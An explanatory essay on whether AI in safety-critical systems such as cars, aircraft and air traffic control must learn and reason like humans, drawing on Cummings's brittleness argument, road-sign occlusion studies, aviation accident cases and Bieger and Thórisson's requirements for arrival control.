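# Must AI in critical systems learn and reason like a human?

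## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

A driver can recognize a stop sign half covered by leaves and brake. A computer vision model, a program that labels what a camera records, may mistake the sign for something else. Some researchers hold that AI has to close this gap before anyone trusts it with cars, aircraft, hospital equipment or power grids. They think this requires systems that learn and reason as people do, because such work keeps producing situations that nobody foresaw. Many safety engineers doubt this and would rather restrict where a machine works and prove what they can about it.

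A branch across a stop sign may prevent an algorithm from recognizing it. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) makes the stronger claim that a partly covered sign, though obvious to a person, becomes "impossible to interpret" for the algorithm. Published tests support only the weaker claim. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) tested autumn leaves over traffic signs, searching for positions that would fool a classifier. With a maple leaf on one stop sign, the classifier labeled it a "pedestrian crossing" with 59% confidence. It still classified the other stop signs correctly in every placement tested, but it misclassified a merge sign with every kind of leaf tested.

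In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images and answers in text, on 30 British signs. When the whole sign was visible, an automated grader gave about 60% of the answers more than 7 points out of 10. That share fell to 28% when half the sign was visible and to 5% when a tenth was visible. Hiding part of a sign clearly reduces accuracy, but a person would also struggle with a tenth of a sign, and newer models may do better, so we can't tell from these results how far a model trails a driver.

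### Critical systems and tolerable failure

A critical system is one whose failure can kill people, cause major damage or stop an essential service. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list many examples in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). They include flight control and collision avoidance in aviation, ventilators and radiation therapy machines in medicine, anti-lock brakes and stability control in road vehicles, and the control systems of the power grid. Plenty of software in the same industries is not critical, such as an airline's booking page, which can fail for an afternoon without hurting anyone.

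No critical system is perfectly safe, and engineers don't require perfect safety. They define risk as the combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, then compare it with the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in that setting. For example, the National Academies observe that an aircraft in military use has a different tolerable risk from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers.

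The unit for "how often" depends on how the system works. Failures per hour suit equipment that runs continuously, such as flight control. Failures per mile suit road vehicles, whose exposure to danger grows with distance. Failures per demand suit equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong, such as a defibrillator or a reactor's emergency shutdown. The unit matters when comparing two figures, because a failure rate that sounds high in one unit can be low in another. If a shutdown system fails once in every thousand demands and is needed once every ten years, it fails on average once in 10,000 years.

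Airlines also measure risk per flight. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. For critical subsystems, they cite failure rates below one in a billion.

### How a learned system is made

In conventional software a programmer writes the rules, whereas in a learned system engineers supply examples and a training procedure adjusts a general-purpose formula until its answers fit them. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a small-scale example. Volunteers photographed road signs in city streets, some in clear view and some behind branches or billboards. The team sorted the 5,746 pictures by hand into 26 types of sign, kept the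 12 types with enough examples, and added pictures from an open collection. Labelled pictures like these are called training data.

The formula takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each type of sign. What it returns depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers of which a large model has millions or billions. A loss function measures how wrong the answers are. The team's own network used a standard one, cross-entropy:

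$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $N$ for the number of pictures, $x_i$ for one picture and $y_i$ for its correct label, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gives that label. A picture adds about 0.1 to the sum if its correct label gets a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the label gets only 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most. The formula doesn't refer to roads or to what a sign is for. For each parameter, the training procedure calculates which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the parameter a small step that way. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.

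A low loss on the training pictures might only mean that the model has memorised them. Engineers therefore hold some labelled pictures out of training and measure accuracy on those. This held-out score fairly predicts performance in use only if the cases in use come from the same source as the test pictures. Mathematical guarantees about a model's error on new data rest on similar assumptions, and the National Academies warn that these are violated in practice.

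Then the engineers install the model, usually frozen, which means its parameters no longer change in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. The maker of a frozen model can still collect data in service, retrain the model and release an update, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again.

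The alternative to freezing is continual learning, in which a system updates itself from new experience while in use, without losing what it already knows. Language models such as GPT-4o also show in-context learning, which means they adapt to instructions or examples in the current input without changing their parameters. This adaptation lasts only as long as that input does.

### Generalisation, distribution shift, transfer and novelty

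The road-sign experiment can illustrate most of the vocabulary for how a model copes with something new. Generalisation is performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Gimaletdinova and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf detector called YOLO11x on 11,000 pictures of fully visible signs, and it then labelled 95% of fully visible signs correctly. (They do not say how they divided pictures between training and testing, so the figure deserves some caution.)

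Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. On partly hidden signs, the same detector scored 64%, and it did worst when more than half of the sign was covered. The team tried to create the missing training examples by pasting squares and stripes over pictures of fully visible signs. Models trained on these pictures scored between 55% and 82% on real hidden signs, so the pasted shapes were a poor substitute for real leaves.

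One common cause of such falls is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If every training picture of one sign came from the same street, the wall behind the sign would predict the right answer in training as well as the sign itself would.

Transfer is using what was learned on one task to learn or perform another. The same team took VGG16, a network already trained to sort other photographs, and retrained all of it on their road signs, clear and hidden together. Its accuracy was 99%, compared with 96% for the network they had designed themselves. Transfer worked less well when they retrained only the final layer of two other pretrained networks, which reached 51% and 52%.

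A novel situation is of a kind that the training data does not cover and the designers did not anticipate. Cummings recounts an example, a 2017 collision in Las Vegas. A truck driver backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, expecting it to back up too, as a human driver would. The shuttle could not reverse and had no rule for the case. The half-hidden stop sign is not novel in this sense, because designers know that leaves can cover signs. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) similarly requires a general-purpose system to accomplish tasks that its designers did not foresee.

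In practice, it is hard to tell an unusual case from a novel one. The National Academies point out that camera and lidar data have so many dimensions that every input lies far from every other, which makes it hard to define what the training data "covers". They call an environment a closed world if engineers have fully mapped and modelled it, and an open world if it can contain obstacles, vehicles or conditions that nobody has modelled. A public road is an open world for most purposes.

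### Three readings of "like a human"

The claim that critical AI must learn and reason like a human can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily.

1. On the *performance reading*, the system must cope with whatever a competent person in the same job copes with. At the junction, the car has to stop.
2. On the *capability reading*, the system must have particular human abilities, such as learning from few examples or reasoning about causes. At the junction, it has to work out from a fragment and its surroundings what the sign must be.
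3. On the *mechanism reading*, the system must work inside as human minds do.

Two of the abilities that come up most often under the capability reading are top-down reasoning and the use of causal models. Top-down reasoning is using knowledge and expectation to interpret incomplete or ambiguous information, as the driver does with the red edge and the two letters. A causal model represents what produces what, and can be used to predict the effect of an action. A driver with a causal model of the junction can predict that if she rolls through, a car on the other road will not slow down, because its driver expects her to stop.

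A system can satisfy the performance reading without satisfying the mechanism reading, as the same stop sign example shows. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, maps an area's stop signs, kerbs and lane markers before its cars operate there. A car with such a map can stop at the right line even when leaves completely cover the sign. Waymo also adds "implied stops" to its maps of car parks that should have stop signs but don't, according to Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*.

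Relying on a map could be considered humanlike, since Waymo (2020) likened its maps to memory and a commuter who passes the junction daily also stops there from memory. The map also won't show a sign put up this morning. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, is a clearer example of a method that human drivers lack. Waymo (2021) described a camera detecting a "stop sign" that is really a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus, and lidar data revealing the mistake. A driver reaches the same answer by knowing about windows and buses. These are a company's descriptions of its own design, so they establish that such a method exists but not how often it succeeds.

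Each reading requires different evidence. Crash statistics measure performance but provide very little evidence about mechanism. A laboratory test of learning from few examples measures capability, and it matters for safety only if the job needs that ability. The mechanism reading is the hardest to test, partly because, as the National Academies note, the internals of large networks are difficult to understand. Someone who shows that a machine fails where a person succeeds has shown a shortfall in performance, but still has to show that only a human-like ability would fix it.

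### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who has also worked at the US highway safety agency, holds that any safety-critical system needs top-down reasoning as well as bottom-up processing of sensor data. This is the capability reading, but she applies it to the whole system, in which a person may supply the part that the machine lacks. She concludes that AI should not run such systems without significant human oversight. Her view has not softened much since. In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, a talk subtitled "a reality check", Cummings (2025) examined California crash data for 2022 and 2023 and discussed perception, planning and the unexpected actions of other road users.

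Kristinn Thórisson, a professor at Reykjavik University, is trying to build general learners that people can trust. In Computer Weekly's *Icelandic researcher advocates for an overhaul of artificial intelligence*, he says future machines most need to handle novelty, manage their own experience, and represent cause and effect. In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) work out requirements for software that would assist air traffic controllers. They argue that a more human style of learning would make AI easier to introduce into the controllers' work, but add that its mechanisms need not "replicate human cognitive mechanisms". So they too accept the capability reading but not the mechanism reading.

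Elsewhere, Thórisson does set requirements for a machine's architecture. He argues that general machine intelligence will need to represent causal relations explicitly and be able to inspect its own knowledge. These requirements fall well short of copying the human mind.

The doubters come mostly from safety engineering. They usually define an operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds) in which a system is meant to operate, such as dry motorways in daylight. They then build assurance, the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use within those conditions. For some components, the evidence can include a mathematical proof that the output never leaves a safe range.

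The FAA's guidance is to "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human," because talking about AI as a colleague blurs who is responsible for safe operation and encourages pilots to expect human-like malfunctions from a machine that fails in other ways. A regulator could accept both reasons and still want a machine that learns from few examples, as people do.

Some of the doubt also extends well beyond whether AI is human-like. The National Academies describe the safety-critical community as sceptical of AI models in general, and report that some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning. A sceptical engineer would find it harder to approve a machine that kept learning in service, as people do, than one that stopped learning before deployment because, as the FAA notes, nobody could qualify each new version in advance.

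## Why might a critical system need to think and learn like a person?

The case for human-like AI in critical systems starts with the person the AI would replace. An airline pilot spends most of a flight on work that an autopilot does well, and is there partly to handle the rare event that nobody planned for. The rest of the argument has four steps.

1. Critical systems sometimes meet situations that nobody foresaw. A machine that handles only foreseen cases will fail sooner or later, which supports the performance reading.
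2. People keep these systems safe in such situations by adapting. This also supports the performance reading, because it sets the standard that a replacement has to reach.
3. People adapt by learning and reasoning in particular ways, for instance by filling in what they can't see from what they expect. This prepares the capability reading by naming the abilities to look for, but so far it is only a claim about people.
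4. A machine that replaces the person needs the same ways of learning and reasoning. This is the capability reading if "the same" means the same abilities, and the mechanism reading if it means the same inner workings.

Unforeseen situations occur even in aviation, where designers have had decades to list what can go wrong. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), in which regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers reviewed cockpit automation for the FAA, cites several. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 went out of control for a time near Perth because its software had accepted data from a faulty motion sensor, and the crew's documents had no instructions for what followed. In 2008 both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow, which had never happened before, and the crew kept the wings level until the aircraft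 hit the ground. Some of the group's interviewees feared that failures that no checklist covered were becoming more common. Cockpit systems now depend on each other so closely that manufacturers struggle to test every combination of faults.

The other three steps are much easier to dispute.

### Brittleness and top-down reasoning

Cummings's 2021 article contains all four steps, though she doesn't number them. She begins with brittleness, her term for an algorithm's inability to generalize or adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions. Most of her examples come from driving. A car loses the lane when snow hides part of a lane marking, and a vision system doesn't label a motorcycle as a motorcycle when it is lying on its side after a crash. In one experiment, four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a classifier classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In another, researchers changed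 an object's label by altering a single pixel.

Engineers usually respond to a failure like this by collecting more examples of it. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubts that it can work for long, because each new type of sensor and each new operating condition requires more data and training. This seems a fair objection to relying on data collection alone, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the human mind.

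She thinks a deeper cause of brittleness is that learned systems reason only from the bottom up, building a model of the world from sensor data, whereas people also reason from the top down at the same time. On a snowy road, a driver sees the snow and some fragments of painted line, which is bottom-up, and then infers from the top down where the rest of the line must run.

Her other illustration is the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three black discs with a wedge missing from each and three V shapes between them. Most people see two overlapping triangles, though one of them isn't drawn. A purely bottom-up description would list three notched discs and three Vs. She argues that the top-down half matters more in a critical system as uncertainty grows. Whether the uncertainty comes from a confusing scene or a faulty sensor, the bottom-up half has less to build on.

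### Four levels of behaviour

To show where each kind of reasoning is used, Cummings extends a well-known scheme by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people operate complex plants. In 1983 Rasmussen divided skilled work into behaviour based on skills, rules and knowledge. Cummings adds expertise as a fourth level and gives a driving example for each.

| Level | What guides the behaviour | Driving example | Uncertainty |
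|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Automatic sensing and movement, after training | Keeping the car between the lane lines | Lowest |
| Rule | A stored procedure that the driver has to select | Seeing a stop sign, slowing down and stopping before it | Somewhat higher |
| Knowledge | A mental model, used to choose a plan for a goal | Working out that a sign half covered by vegetation is a stop sign | Higher |
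| Expertise | Judgement and intuition, with many facts unknown | Facing several traffic signs that contradict each other | Highest |

The uncertainty has a different source at each level. A driver who keeps her lane on a clear day has all the information she needs. At the stop sign, she also has to recognize which procedure applies. When leaves cover the sign, some of the information is missing, and when signs contradict each other, no procedure fits. The levels also work together. Once the driver works out that the hidden sign is a stop sign, she applies the usual rule and brakes as she normally would.

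Cummings thinks machine learning does well at the skill level as long as the sensors are reliable. Symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write down facts and rules, comes close to the rule level. Some researchers hoped to fix brittleness by combining the two. She thinks the combination would still not reach the knowledge and expertise levels, and that progress there requires a way to compute with context and causes.

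The driverless shuttle in Las Vegas is her example of a machine that lacked the level of reasoning it needed. The truck driver was used to other vehicles giving way to him after years of driving, and he didn't know that this one had no driver. People in the shuttle's position negotiate, but the shuttle couldn't make a new plan.

The scheme also explains why a smooth demonstration on a sunny, well-marked road provides little evidence of safety, because the drive mostly stays at the skill level, where uncertainty is lowest. Cummings therefore wants developers to show that a system works in realistic conditions before they sell it. On NASA's scale of technology readiness, she put driverless cars in 2021 at level 6 of 9, which requires a prototype that works in a relevant environment, while level 7 requires one that works in a realistic environment. Her advice would be sound even if her account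 of reasoning were wrong.

### Weaker steps in the argument

Cummings writes that computer vision algorithms typically rely on edge detection, so that where a person sees a tiger, a deep learning algorithm sees clusters of lines. In the ordinary sense of the term, edge detection is a fixed calculation that a programmer chooses. The simplest version subtracts the brightness $I$ of each pixel from that of its right-hand neighbour:

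$$e(i,j) = I(i,j+1) - I(i,j)$$

An edge is any place where this difference is large. For a white line on dark tarmac, $e$ stays near zero on the tarmac and inside the line, and jumps at the line's two borders. If snow covers a border, the jump disappears. A program that found lanes this way would fail just as she describes.

The first layer of a typical deep vision network also combines neighbouring pixels, but the training procedure sets the weights $w$:

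$$h(i,j) = f\Big(\sum_{a,b} w(a,b)\, I(i+a,\,j+b)\Big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ run over a small patch of pixels, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The edge detector above is the special case in which one weight is −1, its neighbour is +1, the rest are zero and $f$ leaves its input unchanged. Training tends to produce some edge-like weights in the first layer, alongside others that respond to color, so she is partly right about the first step. But a deep network has many more layers, which combine these results over larger and larger areas and can learn to respond to textures, parts of objects and an object's surroundings. Such a network could learn that a red fragment on a pole at a junction is probably a stop sign.

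That would be using context, though perhaps not reliably. A shortcut is also context that a network has learned. So the network is brittle, but edges don't explain why, and blaming them makes the problem look more permanent than it may be.

Cummings went further in a 2021 interview for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. She said that a critical system containing a neural network will never work as promised unless it can reason top-down "in the way that humans do". Her reason was that a network can only recognize what matches the weights it has learned. Taken literally, this can't be right, because networks correctly label many pictures they weren't trained on. A more defensible version is that a network does well on inputs similar to its training data, but nobody can say in advance how similar they must be. By saying "in the way that humans do", Cummings also moves from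 the capability reading towards the mechanism reading, without giving a separate argument for it.

Cummings's comparison of human and machine learning also seems lopsided. She writes that the algorithm needs tens of thousands of images of a tiger, whereas people fill in missing information almost instantly and with little or no previous experience. But a driver who guesses where the line runs under the snow has been looking at roads for years, even if this one is new. A fair comparison would count those years, and it would also count a network's earlier training, which is why VGG16 could learn road signs from a few thousand pictures. The tiger example doesn't measure the gap that remains after both corrections, though that gap may well be large.

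The deaths Cummings cites fit her scheme badly. Several Tesla drivers died when Autopilot, a driver assistance feature, failed to detect objects directly in the car's path, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Cummings blames bottom-up systems with inattentive drivers who did not realize that the car still needed their top-down reasoning. But braking for something straight ahead takes little top-down reasoning and is mostly close to the skill level, where she expects machines to do well. Better sensors might have prevented these deaths without making the cars think more like people.

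The shuttle is also a mixed example. It had no reverse gear to use, so even perfect reasoning would not have let it back away, and engineers could now write a rule for reversing trucks. Cummings has a good answer to this. Every surprise looks like a missing rule once it has happened, but the next one will be different, and the machine will still have to handle it. Her claims about what machines currently can't do are less reliable now, because language models that work through a problem in text before answering appeared only after she wrote.

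### How well do people adapt?

The aviation industry counts the accidents that people cause but hardly ever counts the ones they prevent, according to researchers at NASA. Analysts often attribute 70% to 80% of aviation accidents to human error. In 2016, when Uber was planning an air taxi service, it named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and inferred that full autonomy was the quickest route to safety. The NASA researchers objected that this inference uses only half of the data.

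Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, used a thought experiment to show how much accident records leave out. Jets worldwide made about 244 million departures from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of the other flights, they did so on about 48.8 million flights. Under these assumptions, pilots managed a malfunction on some 157,000 flights for every accident that involved human error.

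The ratio does not mean that pilots averted 48.8 million crashes. The 20% comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which drew on what trained observers recorded in the cockpit during normal flights. The group counted a malfunction as a "threat" if it could complicate the flight and potentially reduce safety margins. This is a low bar, and many such faults have a checklist. The calculation also leaves open what a machine would have done in the pilots' place. It does show that accident counts alone are not enough to determine whether pilots make flying safer or more dangerous.

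To find out what pilots and controllers actually do, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and 12 air traffic controllers, who had 33 years' experience on average. They asked each pilot to describe a specific unplanned event. They then sorted the answers into four abilities:

- anticipating, such as predicting that a published arrival procedure won't work today
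- monitoring, such as listening to other crews on the radio for signs of trouble
- responding, such as slowing down to make room for another aircraft
- learning, such as judging a risk by what happened in similar conditions before

Ten of the 12 controllers said they adapted in this way at least once in every session at their position. Nine said at least once a week they made traffic decisions that the written procedures didn't specify.

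These are small samples of people describing their own work. The team interviewed whichever pilots were available and willing, and did not ask them how often such events occurred. The team also gave the controllers a presentation on resilience before asking whether they showed any, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

Holbrook and colleagues therefore looked for the same behaviour in flight recordings. They took 500 flights that were flying too fast at 1,000 feet during descent and 500 that were not, and trained a neural network to detect the conditions that lead to excessive speed. On some of the safe flights, the network's risk score rose, then fell after the pilot acted, in one case by selecting a lower speed and in another by slowing the descent. The team also studied 980 departures from Barcelona, where pilots must test the control surfaces before take-off but may choose when.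 Nearly half did so while turning onto the taxiway beside the runway. The team suggests that pilots have less to do there and can see how soon they will take off, though recordings can't show a pilot's reasons.

Other figures suggest that such adjustment is normal. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reports that only one flight in ten exactly follows the plan the crew first entered in the flight computer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, of which only 12.4% fully kept to the height and position in the published arrival procedure. Some of the crews that deviated may have been avoiding storms, and others may have been imprecise.

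So people in aviation adjust constantly and draw on experience to do it, as claimed. The evidence that they handle novel situations well is weaker, because late changes of route and slow aircraft ahead are familiar to every pilot. The speed study even hints that at least one part of anticipating may not require anything like a human mind, since a network trained on recordings could pick out risky conditions before the pilot corrected them. The team didn't test whether the network could also choose the right correction.

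The record of human failure is just as long. Investigators identified a manual flying error in more than 60% of the accident reports that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed. In 27%, a pilot had put the automatic system in the wrong mode. In over half, the pilots had lost track of what the aircraft was doing and were not ready to take control when they had to.

### Two Airbus crews in 2009

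Two accidents less than five months apart show that trained crews can respond differently to a surprise. On January 15, 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the crew turned back towards LaGuardia and tried several times to restart the engines before landing on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five with serious injuries, according to *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation.

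The NTSB concluded that ditching in the river gave a better chance of survival than trying to reach an airport, as the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group notes. According to the official statement of causes, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, the industry didn't train crews in ditching, and the FAA had approved the aircraft for ditching without establishing whether pilots could meet the required conditions with no engine thrust. In Cummings's scheme, the decision to ditch belongs at the level of expertise, where uncertainty is highest.

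Human judgement was only part of the reason everyone survived. The emergency overloaded the captain, and his difficulty holding his intended speed on the final approach contributed to the fuselage damage. The aircraft's software also helped by limiting how far the nose could rise, which protects the wings from stalling, or losing much of their lift. According to Rosenkrans (2010) in *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)*, the NTSB also acknowledged that luck played a part.

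On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected. The engines still worked, and the speed readings recovered within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and slowed until it stalled, then fell into the ocean. The crew never recognized the stall, even though the stall warning at one point sounded for 54 seconds without a break.

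The automation made the pilots' task harder. When the airspeed readings failed, the flight computers dropped the stall protection that investigators later credited in the Hudson landing. The stall warning also cut out when the measured speed fell too low for the computers to accept as valid, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm. The BEA also noted that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

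Both crews used top-down reasoning. The Air France pilots also interpreted confusing information in light of their expectations, and the BEA considered it possible that the pilot thought the aircraft was flying too fast. When an expectation is wrong, it fills gaps in information incorrectly and can lead people to dismiss a correct warning. Cummings presents top-down reasoning as what keeps people safe under uncertainty, but she says little about this risk.

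A simple rule might have worked better than improvisation. A pilot who loses the airspeed readings can set the nose angle and engine power to values known to keep the aircraft flying, and wait. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group considers this kind of training very effective for sensor failures. A machine could follow the same rule without understanding why the probes had failed. But no comparable rule would have led the US Airways crew to choose the river unless someone had already thought to write it.

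### What automation leaves for people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why crews like the one on flight 447 end up in this position. In "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial process control, she observed that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's job becomes handling the hardest cases and watching the machine in between.

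Bainbridge argued that people are poorly placed to monitor an automated system or to take over from it. Skills fade when people don't use them, so an operator who takes over after months of watching may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state, which someone who has been running it by hand knows far better than someone who has been watching a screen. She noted that even a motivated person can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

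Evidence from airlines mostly supports her view, though much of it is opinion. Almost every organization that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual flying skills, but few could provide direct evidence, because airlines don't usually collect it. The group does cite a 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues, who found significant differences between the control movements of pilots from more and less automated aircraft, especially when something had gone wrong. Some trainers said pilots who learn by watching automated systems keep watching when they have to fly by hand, and react late.

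The same group reports that crews broke off and climbed away from only 3% of the unstable landing approaches in the data. When they did, they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, 98% of the time. Lack of practice is one explanation, but the manoeuvre is also demanding in itself, and many of these exceedances may have been minor.

Bainbridge's argument weakens both sides of the dispute. If automation leaves people the hardest cases and takes away their practice, then the errors in accident reports exaggerate how badly people adapt. A pilot who flew by hand every day might have recovered flight 447. But her argument also undermines Cummings's recommendation of significant human oversight, because the overseer gets less practice as the machine improves. The inattentive Tesla drivers were overseers of this kind. Designers can respond by making people practise, as the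 PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group recommends for manual flying. They can also keep the machine out of conditions where it might need help, or build one that handles the rare cases alone. The last option makes the performance reading harder to satisfy.

### From how people do it to how a machine must do it

If people keep critical systems safe, often enough, by drawing on experience and reasoning from what they expect, then those abilities can be sufficient for the job. But evidence about people can't show that a machine needs them, because some other kind of system might do the same job by other means.

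Sceptics can point to cases where a device already protects against a hazard without understanding it as a person would. In cloud, a pilot stays clear of a mountain by keeping a mental picture of where the aircraft is. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and sounds an alarm if the aircraft is at risk of hitting it. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group credits these systems, together with landing procedures that guide the aircraft's descent, with a significant reduction in the risk of flying an airworthy aircraft into the ground. An engineer could approach the rest of a pilot's job in the same way, by identifying the hazard each human ability protects against, then either removing that hazard or guarding against it with the simplest device whose behaviour anyone can verify.

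Defenders of human-like AI can reply that a device like the terrain alarm covers a hazard somebody had already listed, and that the alarm still relies on a pilot to pull up. Nobody can test a machine on unforeseen hazards before it enters service, so engineers have to judge it by something else. The abilities that have helped people through many different kinds of surprise are a sensible place to start. Airlines can't rehearse every emergency with their pilots either, so they also check whether a pilot understands the aircraft.

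This is probably the best argument for the capability reading, but it treats human-like abilities as evidence that a machine will cope, not as a requirement. It doesn't support the mechanism reading. Holbrook and colleagues also want designers to study pilots, but in order to build machines that reproduce the behaviour that creates safety, however those machines work internally. The evidence is also only as good as the link between ability and performance. Examiners can rely on a pilot's answers because they know a good deal about how people who give such answers go on to fly. Someone would have to establish that link from scratch for a machine.

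## Which capabilities would such a system need?

Anyone who wants to treat abilities as evidence that a machine will cope must first decide which abilities to look for. One way is to pick a job and work out what it demands of whoever does it. Another is to start from a theory of how people think and list what makes their thinking so flexible. The resulting lists overlap less than one might expect. An advantage of the list drawn from a job is that each item should correspond to something that can go wrong in that job.

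### Requirements for arrival control

Bieger and Thórisson listed 19 requirements for a machine that could do arrival control, the air traffic control job of putting incoming aircraft into an efficient order while keeping a minimum distance between them. They wanted a system that could begin with this job and later take on a controller's other work, such as planning routes, handing aircraft over to neighbouring zones and answering pilots' requests.

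Two facts about the work explain many of the requirements. Rules and directives can change from one day to the next, so a team that wrote the software by hand would have to keep rewriting it. Controllers have also spent about a century refining procedures that aim to prevent every crash, and they won't hand the whole job to a machine at once. Even a machine with a better average record than people might never enter service if nobody could rule out unpredictable failures. Automation therefore has to take over one function at a time, working alongside a controller who does the rest. This constraint comes from the workplace more than from the nature of intelligence, and some of the requirements would no longer apply if a country built a control service for machines alone.

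The requirements fall into four groups, one of which covers ways of learning. The system should learn from examples that come with the right answer, from data with no feedback, from rewards, and from teaching. Teaching includes demonstrations, explanations, arguments and written material, and is probably the hardest to learn from. For example, an air traffic controller who turns an aircraft left may be making room for another aircraft or avoiding a storm. A system that copies the turn without working out the reason will repeat it when that reason doesn't apply.

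Cumulative learning means that new knowledge builds on old knowledge without damaging it. Bieger and Thórisson divide it into five abilities:

- learning several tasks, together or in sequence
- learning from experience as it arrives, without going over it many times
- continuing to learn throughout its working life, with no designer stepping in
- transfer from earlier tasks to later ones
- learning from very few examples, or from being told once

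The system must also stay willing to give up what it has learned, since any of it could turn out to be wrong.

The third group, flexibility, has seven items. Users must be able to switch off any individual function. The system has to recognize the limits of its competence and notify a person when its confidence is low. It should withstand unannounced changes, or at worst degrade gradually, and should adapt quickly to announced ones. It should take on new duties through training alone, without being shut down for reprogramming. It has to manage time, including by interrupting one task for a more urgent one. It must accept inputs of varying size, because the number of aircraft in range keeps changing.

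The last group of capabilities makes the system's decisions understandable. The system should express what it has learned in a form people can read, such as rules or program code. People should be able to trace how it reached a decision, at least in outline, and its functions should be small enough to check automatically.

Some of these items clearly come from the job, since aircraft come and go and directives change. It is less clear which part of arrival control requires learning without feedback, and Bieger and Thórisson don't say. They also borrowed the list's layered layout from a standard psychological model of human abilities, so the list doesn't come only from the task.

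Calling all the requirements necessary seems too strong, at least for continuous learning. If engineers retrained and checked a system overnight, it might keep up with most new directives without learning throughout the day. Continuous learning also conflicts with automatic checking, because each change could invalidate the last check.

### A new minimum distance this morning

Such a system would need to adapt to announced changes. For example, if the minimum separation distance changes, people should be able to tell the system, and it should adapt almost instantly.

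Suppose that a directive this morning raises the minimum from 3 to 5 nautical miles. If aircraft approach in a line at speed $v$ with spacing $s$, the number landing per hour is

$$r = \frac{v}{s}$$

With aircraft approaching at 140 knots, the runway could take about 47 an hour yesterday and can take 28 today. Besides widening the last gap before the runway, the system has to slow aircraft much further out, put some into holding patterns and warn the neighbouring zones, so the one change in spacing alters almost every plan.

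Whether the system can do this depends on where the old number was. A planning program might store the minimum distance $s_{\min}$ explicitly and reject any plan that breaks the condition

$$d_{ij}(t) \ge s_{\min} \quad \text{for every pair of aircraft } i, j \text{ and every time } t$$

where $d_{ij}(t)$ is the distance between two aircraft. Someone types in the new value, and the next plan respects it. Now suppose engineers had instead trained a network to imitate recordings of controllers who always worked to 3 miles. No single parameter stands for the distance, because the habit of leaving 3 miles is spread across many of them. To change it by retraining, the engineers would need examples at 5 miles, and this morning there aren't any. Bieger and Thórisson count retraining one module as intermediate adaptivity and retraining the whole system as a lack of it.

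The engineers could have avoided the problem by making the minimum distance one of the network's inputs and training it in a simulator on many different values. Then the network too could have adapted at once, within the range of values it was trained on.

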